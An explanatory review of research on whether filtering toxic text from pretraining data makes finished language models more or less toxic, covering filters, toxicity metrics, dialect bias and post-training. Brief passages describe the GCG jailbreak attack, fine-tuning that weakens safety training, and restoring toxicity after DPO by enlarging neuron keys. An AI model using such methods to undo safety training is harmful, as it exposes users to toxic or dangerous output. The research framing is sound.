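# Does filtering toxic data from pretraining help or hurt a language model once post-training is counted?

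## What is toxic-data filtering, and how is its success measured?

Toxic-data filtering means removing rude, hateful or threatening text from a language model's training data before training begins. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. A model tends to reproduce the kind of text it learned from, so many developers remove the toxic text first. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that a model which has seen some toxic text can end up less toxic than one that has seen almost none, once its developers have finished adjusting it. Judging this claim requires knowing what the filters remove and how researchers measure a model's toxicity.

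"Toxic" here does not include instructions for making weapons or text about AI systems that misbehave. Developers sometimes filter those too, but for other reasons, and the evidence about them is separate.

### From web crawl to finished model

The raw material usually comes from Common Crawl, which publishes regular multi-terabyte snapshots of the web. Developers extract the text from the pages, keep the languages they want and then clean the result. In *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that developers usually discard low-quality text first, then delete duplicates, then filter for toxicity. Some filtering happens earlier, as in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, where Penedo and colleagues (2023) discarded pages based on their web addresses before extracting any text.

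The stages of training are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then training on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a short stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to behave like an assistant. Post-training is everything done afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, and it produces the finished model that people use.

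Training the base model for the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. The developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Developers can't repeat pretraining as readily, so a toxicity filter they come to regret is expensive to undo.

Post-training includes several different methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write or collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. The examples show the model good answers but no bad ones to avoid.

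Direct preference optimisation (DPO), by contrast, trains on prompts that are each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference to keep the new model from changing too much.

In prompting, the developer puts an instruction before the user's text without changing the model itself. The instruction Li and colleagues tested begins "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". They also count steering, which shifts the model's internal activations while it writes, as post-training. Olmo 3 also goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

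### How a filter decides what to remove

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts toxicity filters into web-address lists, word lists and classifiers. All three can wrongly flag civil text as toxic. An example of civil text is "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment," a sentence the research group AlgorithmWatch used as a test.

A web-address list blocks whole sites, so it removes every comment on a site it classes as pornographic but leaves in a vicious reply on an unlisted news site. Arnett and colleagues note that such lists may work well against pornography but do not directly address other offensive text. The developers of Llama 3 and of FineWeb, a large public web dataset, both used one.

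Word-list filters check a document's text but not its meaning. The best-known case is C4, a dataset that Google researchers built from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They deleted every document containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. Our sentence contains no listed word, but "sex" is on the list, so if another commenter on the same page mentions sex education, the filter deletes the whole page.

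*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without its word blocklist. The blocklist reduced the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, about 8%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, about 21%. The deleted documents were therefore much longer than average, as expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a document. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

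A classifier is a small model that gives each text a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which text is dropped. The usual example is the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried thresholds from 0.95, which removes only the most toxic documents, down to 0.3. They report that Perspective's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective gave our sentence a score of 0.32, but gave it 0.03 when it began "As a French man". A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore delete the Black woman's comment and keep the Frenchman's, while a threshold of 0.5 would keep both.

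*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model of that name, describes dropping the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each language, rather than using a fixed threshold. This rule removes the same share of documents from every language, regardless of how toxic that language's web text is overall.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters, including the C4 list, over Common Crawl text and asked two annotators to judge 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This is not an error rate for the web at large, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which their automated systems disagreed, and they used only two annotators, both linguistics students. But it suggests that a good part of what filters remove is not toxic to a human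 reader. Filters also seem to miss some toxic text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, a separate safety model put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, though this model can also be wrong.

The amount of text removed also depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied several filters to web sentences that mention named people. The C4 list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the person's gender and origin, while Perspective removed about 0.1%. Datasets described as "filtered for toxicity" can therefore differ greatly, and outsiders often cannot tell which filter was used. Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers disclosed less over time. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that did not mention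 any such filter. Some developers still report filtering. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a dedicated classifier for prohibited content in a pipeline that supplied data for 20.7 trillion tokens of training.

### What a toxicity score means

Most research on this question takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a service that scores comments. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service scores insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks separately, but researchers mostly use the single toxicity score.

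Researchers disagree about how to read that number. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. They argue that the score measures neither how severe a text is nor how many people would object to it. This objection seems right, so a model that scores 20 shouldn't be read as "half as toxic" as one that scores 40. The score is still useful for ranking models tested in the same way at the same time.

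Scoring texts at the same time matters because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon et al., 2023) rescored an old set of prompts with a newer version. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 models changed order. Comparing toxicity figures across papers is therefore a bad idea.

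If a developer uses Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, its mistakes in filtering won't show up in the grades. Li and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because their clean data came from C4 and they used Perspective only for grading.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and stopped taking new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. Later researchers will be able to compare against those scores, but they will not be able to score a new model's output with Perspective.

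### Measuring the model

To find out how toxic a model is, researchers give it the beginning of a text and score what it writes next. The prompts most often come from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, a quarter of them from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The model gets the first half and writes 25 continuations. If $T(y_{p,i})$ is the Perspective score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $P$ is the set of prompts, then

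$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{1 \le i \le 25} T(y_{p,i}).$$

This is the average of the worst cases. A related measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches a toxicity score of 0.5. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 after toxic prompts and 0.48 even after harmless ones. Li and colleagues use a sample of 3,000 of these prompts and report toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

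Perspective relies heavily on rude words, but hatred is often expressed politely. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for such cases, with 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Some are benign and some are hateful, and the hateful ones are mostly implicit. Researchers prompt a model with these statements and score its output. This test is weaker because the scores also come from Perspective, which is poor at spotting implicit hatred.

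Researchers can also use ToxiGen to test whether a model recognises a statement as toxic. Longpre and colleagues call this toxicity identification and measure it separately from toxic generation, since a model may do well on one measure and badly on the other, and recognising toxic text does not imply a tendency to produce it.

Detoxifying a model is trivial if nothing else matters, because a model that writes only blank lines is never rude. Researchers therefore check what the treatment costs in general ability, often through cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text:

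$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Li and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 for their model trained on clean data, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right tokens was about 7%. At a loss of 2.9, that would drop to about 5.5%. Small differences in loss are therefore worth noticing, but they don't show which abilities suffered, so researchers also use benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

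Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Li and colleagues tested 200 such prompts with GCG, an automated attack that uses access to the model's internals to find wording that makes it comply. Tone doesn't affect ASR, so polite bomb-making instructions count as a successful attack, even though Perspective would probably give them a toxicity score near zero.

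### What "filtering helps" can mean

People who say that filtering helps may mean only that the base model writes less toxic text. That is the easiest version to test, and Li and colleagues do not dispute it. But few people use a base model directly. Most users care whether the finished model is less toxic, after SFT, DPO, prompting or whatever else its developer applies, and Li and colleagues think filtering can backfire there.

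Successful filtering can also mean that the finished model stays safe after other people download and modify it. Arnett and colleagues point out that a company that serves its model through a website can screen what goes in and what comes out, whereas a developer who releases the model's weights cannot. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and even benign fine-tuning, on school mathematics for example, can weaken earlier safety training. Filtering might therefore matter even if it did not improve the model as released, because a model that never saw the toxic text has learned nothing from it for later training to uncover. However, anyone determined enough can still train the model on the missing text themselves.

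## What does filtering do to the model before post-training?

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data makes a base model write less of it, but also tends to make the model worse at recognising toxicity and slightly worse at answering ordinary questions. It is harder to tell how much of that loss comes from missing the toxic text and how much from having less text overall.

### Toxicity against capability

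In 2023, Longpre and colleagues ran what was then the largest public study of how pretraining data affects a model. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of two datasets: C4 without its word blocklist, and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of web pages, books, code, court filings and scientific papers. For the toxicity experiments, they filtered both datasets with Perspective at five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter that deletes the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

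To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sentence openings about gender, race and religion, and counted the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. For toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful or offensive statements and tested whether it could tell new ones from harmless statements. For question answering, they fine-tuned each model on the Natural Questions dataset and tested it on about 30 sets of questions. The table gives the average percentage change relative to the model trained on all of C4.

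| Perspective threshold | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter reduced toxic generation, but the model still often produced toxic text. The share of toxic prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 85% to 55%, and the share for harmless prompts fell from 42% to 20%. Perspective scored whole documents, so a long, mostly civil page with a few insults could stay in the data.

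The model's ability to identify toxic text fell most at the last step, mainly on DynaHate, a test whose examples are designed to fool classifiers. Its score on the final round of DynaHate fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while its ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Fine-tuning on labelled toxic statements did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining. A developer who filters out weapons instructions may want such a lasting gap in knowledge, but a model that can't recognise insults is worse at moderating comments.

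The smaller changes in the table are less reliable. Longpre and colleagues could afford only one pretraining run per dataset, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ slightly, with 91.2 in one and 93.1 in the other on the same identification test. A drop of 0.7% therefore means little by itself. The steady decline as the threshold falls is more convincing, and it also appeared on the Pile, where the strictest filter cut toxic generation by 31% and identification by 2.7%.

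The C4 word list was less efficient than the Perspective classifier. It deleted 21% of the data and cut toxic generation by 26%, while Perspective, at a threshold of 0.7, deleted 14% and cut toxic generation by 24%. However, Perspective was also used to measure the toxicity of the output, which gave its filter an advantage.

These models had not been through the general post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Fine-tuning on one task shows what a model can learn to do, but not how well it would do the task from a prompt alone, which is how most people now use language models. Longpre and colleagues suspect that performance after fine-tuning and performance from a prompt are correlated. They also concluded that, since developers can curb toxic output afterwards, pretraining should prioritise recognising toxicity over avoiding it. Li and colleagues argued for a similar conclusion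 two years later.

### Less toxic data, or just less data?

Deleting toxic documents also shrinks the dataset, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this may explain the drop in question-answering performance. Their strictest filter removed 39% of C4. They did not train a model on C4 with a random 39% removed, which would have been the natural control.

The filtered models got as much training as the unfiltered one, however. The study lists a single number of training steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, which works out to about 185 billion tokens. C4 without its blocklist has about 198 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model was trained on nearly all of its data once. The most heavily filtered model went through a smaller dataset about one and a half times, so its training text was less varied.

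The study's other experiments suggest that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Removing code and mathematics from the Pile, 19% of the data, hardly changed question-answering performance. Removing books, only 7% of the data, lowered it by 2.7%, the same drop that the strictest toxicity filter caused on C4. Books were also the most toxic part of the Pile by Perspective's scores, since they contain much swearing and sex. A toxicity filter that deletes many books could therefore do more harm than the amount of text it removes would suggest.

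The inverse filter supports the same conclusion. It removed the least toxic 8% of C4, and question answering improved, which having less data can't explain. But toxic text may not have caused the improvement either, because the least toxic pages on the web may also be the dullest, such as product listings.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran the missing control on a much smaller scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models similar to BERT, an early Google model that learns by filling in missing words, on a corpus of about 100 million words. A classifier labelled 3% of its sentences as toxic. Removing toxic sentences reduced the models' social bias, measured by how often they preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, but it also hurt their performance. Removing as many non-toxic sentences hurt performance just as much without reducing bias as much. In this case,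 performance fell because the models had less text, and bias fell because they had less toxic text. But removing any text probably hurts a model trained on so little, and that is less true of a model trained on C4.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, come closest to separating the two effects at a larger scale, because they measured loss on civil and toxic text separately. They started from standard C4, which the word blocklist had already thinned, and filtered it again at much stricter Perspective thresholds. Their models all had 1.4 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. The toxicity probabilities in the table are for toxic prompts.

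| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Toxicity probability | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter deleted 43% of the documents, yet the model's loss rose by only 0.02 on the least toxic text, compared with 0.66 on the most toxic. The filter mainly reduced the model's ability to predict toxic text, as intended. General ability also declined somewhat, since loss on Wikipedia articles rose by 0.10. But the model became clearly weaker only when the filter deleted 78% of the documents. Its loss was then about the same as that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

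A mild filter probably reduces capability only slightly. Apertus's developers drop about 5% of documents. Longpre and colleagues deleted roughly the same share at a threshold of 0.9, and question answering fell by 0.7%. Models pretrained on measured amounts of 4chan posts test the effect of toxic text on capability more directly.

Welbl and colleagues also tested screening the model's output, which reduced toxicity more than any of their data filters. They sampled up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier judged one harmless. On toxic prompts, this alone lowered the unfiltered model's toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31, and adding the strictest data filter lowered it to 0.08.

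They also tried an early form of steering called PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier trained on the model's own activations. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) was 0.73 on the filtered model and 0.78 on the unfiltered one, so filtering had made toxicity slightly harder to detect inside the model. The filtered model was still far less toxic after steering, at 0.37 against 0.76. This is evidence against the pattern that Li and colleagues later reported, although PPLM was a weak treatment here, barely changing either model's response to toxic prompts.

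### Why quality filters raised toxicity

Many developers also filter for quality, which can make a model generate more toxic text. Longpre and colleagues tested this with a classifier that Google had built for its PaLM model, rating pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Deleting the lowest-rated pages from C4 raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. It also improved question answering by 0.7% to 2.5% on average, even when more than half of C4 was gone.

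The most likely reason is that most low-quality text isn't toxic. Pages of advertising or repeated keywords are rarely offensive, while the classifier rates a violent novel as well written. In both C4 and the Pile, highly toxic documents got better quality scores than the least toxic ones. Removing low-quality pages therefore increases the share of toxic text in what remains.

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this directly on web sentences that mention named people. One of their quality classifiers was trained to favour pages like the ones Reddit users linked to and upvoted. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those flagged by word lists or toxicity classifiers, so the toxic share rose by about a quarter.

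That can't be the whole explanation, because toxic generation should then have fallen when Longpre and colleagues deleted the highest-quality pages instead, but it rose by 10%. Their only explanation is that a single quality score is too crude. Part of the increase may also be measurement error. Their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 also differ on the prompts about identity, with 3.4% toxic continuations in one and 3.9% in the other. Comparing the quality-filtered models with the second set would roughly halve the increase.

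### Whose language the model loses

Every filtering threshold that Welbl and colleagues used would delete the Black woman's comment from AlgorithmWatch's test and keep the Frenchman's. Their trained models show the cumulative effect of such deletions.

Filtering raised the models' loss, compared with the unfiltered model on the same texts, more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. This widened an existing gap, because the unfiltered model already predicted the white-aligned tweets better. Loss also rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, creating a gap where the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

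Average loss can hide far worse gaps, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that screen a model's output. If such a filter accepts at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the model writes, it can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 continuations about actresses, so that $\varepsilon = 0.01$. On a text of 100 tokens, the average loss per token rises by less than 0.05, which few researchers would notice. So although a large gap in loss is good evidence of bias, a model with a small gap may still be biased. Some researchers warn that similar problems affect data filtering.

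Toxicity scores can mislead too. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictest model's continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5. Human readers judged most of the heavily detoxified models' texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. A developer who kept tightening the filter to remove these outputs would mostly be removing mentions of gay people. The filter did help, however. In a small test with human raters, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 11% to 2% for prompts in African-American English and from 10% to 4% for prompts in white-aligned English.

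Detoxifying the model after pretraining, instead of filtering its data, does not avoid the problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four such methods on a version of GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a loss of $L$, so lower is better. One method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, in which a second, smaller model influences each word, stronger treatment did more damage. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and at GeDi's strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

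Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier learns to associate the names of those groups with toxicity. A pretraining filter trained on similar labels makes the same mistakes. The loss of minority language is therefore a reason to improve the labels, and it counts against filtering only if the developer has a less biased way to detoxify the model afterwards.

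In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public pretraining datasets for African-American English. C4's blocklist had removed 37% of the documents that their classifier assigned to the dialect, close to what Dodge and colleagues had found. Most of the 16 language, toxicity and quality filters they tested were also more likely to keep white mainstream English than African-American English.

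But native speakers who read samples from C4 found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so some of what the blocklist deleted would have taught a model little about how anyone speaks. Selecting for quality may also remove more of the dialect than filtering out toxicity does. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered dataset, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages.

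Stranisci and Hardmeier studied how filtering affects the people mentioned in web pages rather than the people who write them. They matched names in pages from August 2024 to a database of 10.8 million people and counted the mentions that each filter removed. Every word list and toxicity classifier they tried removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The C4 list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men.

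Among Western women, this filter and similar ones most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, and many developers would want those pages removed. The filters also removed at most a few per cent of mentions, a small loss compared with the 15% to 78% of documents that Welbl and colleagues deleted. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so it remains unclear whether losses of this size change what a model can do.

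### Does a large enough model need a filter?

Most of these experiments used models of about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may cope better with bad data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, concluded that with enough compute the best filter is no filter. They asked for the lowest loss that a developer could reach from a given dataset if computing power cost nothing:

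$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, which turns a dataset $D$ into a model with $M$ parameters after $N$ steps, and $\ell$ is that model's loss on test text. The experiments used random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often trained for many passes over the same data. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the tokens and the strictest kept 2%.

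The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions, even though the researchers measured loss on cleaner text than raw Common Crawl (C4, educational web pages and synthetic textbooks). They then added junk to the raw data. Documents with their words in random order made small models worse, but moderate amounts improved the 330-million-parameter model after enough training.

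Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn good and bad text separately, while in a small model the two interfere with each other. They expect an exception for false text that looks normal, such as a page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen, because the model has no cue to treat it differently. Toxic text is probably not part of this exception, since an insult is usually easy to tell from an encyclopedia entry.

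Few developers can act on this yet, because the compute required grows with the size of the dataset. A one-billion-parameter model trained on raw data needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample to outperform a model trained on data from a standard filter, and about ten passes when the sample was 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would outperform filtered text at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain useful until then.

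They also studied quality filtering, which removes far more text than a typical toxicity filter. Restoring the most toxic 5% of a dataset should therefore improve capability much less than dropping a quality filter, if at all. They did no post-training and did not measure how toxic their models were, so we can't tell whether the models with lower loss on the raw text would also have been more toxic.

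## Why judge pretraining and post-training together?

Most people use finished models, so a toxicity filter is useful to them only if its advantage survives post-training. Li and colleagues argue that it may not survive, and that developers should therefore choose the pretraining data and the post-training method together, which they call co-design. Their argument has two premises:

- What matters is how toxic a model is when people use it, which is after post-training.
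- Post-training does not lower the toxicity of every base model by the same amount.

If both are true, the least toxic base model might not become the least toxic finished model. So filtering could backfire, but whether it does depends on how much more post-training helps the unfiltered model.

### When filtering backfires

Let $M(D)$ be the base model that results from pretraining on data $D$, and let $P$ be a post-training method, so that $P(M(D))$ is the finished model. If $T$ is a model's toxicity and $L$ its loss on ordinary text, the developer's problem is

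$$\min_{D,\,P}\ T\big(P(M(D))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\big(P(M(D))\big)\le \ell.$$

The limit $\ell$ holds capability fixed.

A developer who filters first picks the data that gives the least toxic base model, then picks the best post-training for that model. A joint search of datasets and post-training methods covers that combination and all the others, so its best result can't be worse and may be better. But it requires pretraining another model for each dataset tried.

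Now compare a filtered dataset with an unfiltered one. Let $t_F$ and $t_U$ be the toxicity of the two base models, with $t_F < t_U$, and let $r_F$ and $r_U$ be the largest reductions that the developer's post-training can achieve within the limit on loss. Filtering makes the finished model worse when $t_F - r_F > t_U - r_U$, which rearranges to

$$r_U - r_F > t_U - t_F.$$

The unfiltered model ends up better only if post-training improves it more than it improves the filtered model, and the difference exceeds the filtered model's lead before post-training. The table shows two cases with invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

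| Post-training method (invented) | Filtered model, starting at 30 | Unfiltered model, starting at 40 | Less toxic finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 22 | 28 | Filtered |
| Thorough | 18 | 14 | Unfiltered |

The mild method lowers the unfiltered model's toxicity by 12 points and the filtered model's by 8. The filtered model started 10 points lower, so it still ends up 6 points lower, and filtering helps. The thorough method lowers the unfiltered model's toxicity by 26 points and the filtered model's by 12, so the unfiltered model ends up 4 points lower. If an even stronger method could bring the filtered model down to 10, but only by pushing its loss above the limit, that result wouldn't count, because the developer would have given up too much capability to get it.

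So the second premise is not enough by itself. Filtering can still be the right choice even when post-training works better on the unfiltered model, as the mild method does. The answer also depends on which post-training methods the developer has.

### The Llama 2 precedent

Before Li and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind in models pretrained partly on 4chan posts, developers at Meta had made a similar argument. In *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of downloadable models, they write that they left out sites known to hold a lot of personal information but did no further filtering. They give three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, they would avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data, and the chat version could "generalize more effectively during safety tuning with fewer examples".

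The report later presents this as something the developers observed, but neither statement comes with a number or a comparison to a filtered model. Its supporting citations include papers by Welbl et al. and Xu et al., which showed that detoxification harms minority language but did not measure how many safety examples a model needs. A classifier also judged only about 0.2% of the English documents in Llama 2's unfiltered data more likely toxic than not, so Llama 2 provides little evidence about a dataset that is 10% toxic.

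The report shows that the ranking of base models by toxicity changes after post-training. It gives the percentage of toxic responses to ToxiGen prompts for several 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| Llama 2 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| MPT | 22.32 | 16.33 |

Falcon had the least toxic base model, but Llama 2 was the least toxic after post-training, so a base model's toxicity is a poor guide to the finished model's. These figures can't show that the same post-training would have worked less well on Falcon, because each developer used its own, and Meta's included about 100,000 safety examples. Filtering may not even be the reason Falcon's base model started with low toxicity, since the 40-billion-parameter base model in the same family scored 23.44.

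### A better base model that made a worse finished one

A fairer test gives the same post-training to base models that differ in only one respect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, which studied the length of pretraining. They fine-tuned snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. They used the same instruction data each time but chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each snapshot.

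The base model kept improving until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the final snapshot was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It performed only as well as a snapshot with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning disturbs what a model has learned, and that the same disturbance does more damage after longer pretraining. They tested this on much smaller models by adding random noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more a fixed amount of noise raised its perplexity. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the extra damage, but later it didn't. Filtering involves the same inequality, but for toxicity instead of capability.

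Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. Their explanation uses sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. In simple networks trained at a constant learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ and stay near that value, so a lower learning rate allows a sharper model. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning increased suddenly at the point where its developers had begun lowering the rate.

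Rofin and colleagues concede that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate also may not fully explain fragility. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for all their small models, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the two accounts may be compatible.

Post-training settings also matter. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to the same training loss with smaller steps, it forgot less. Overtraining thus depends on both stages, and a developer who looked only at the base model would miss it. It may also depend on model size, because Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. These studies show that the ranking of base models can reverse even when every model gets the same fine-tuning data, though none of them concerns toxicity.

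### Does post-training remove toxicity?

Li and colleagues took their inspiration from two studies of what post-training leaves behind. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which the network compares with its current internal state $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to that state in proportion to the match:

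$$\text{output}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns poor matches into numbers near zero, so most neurons contribute little at any moment.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal state, with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with the classifier's toxic direction. Many of these raised the probability of swear words or insults, and subtracting just one from the model's internal state during text generation cut toxicity by about a third.

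Next they ran DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations. Average toxicity on 1,199 especially provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic values and nearly everything else in the network were practically unchanged. Many tiny changes had moved the internal state away from the toxic keys, so the toxic neurons fired less. Those neurons still worked, however, and when the researchers made seven of the toxic keys ten times larger, toxicity returned to 0.458 while perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same.

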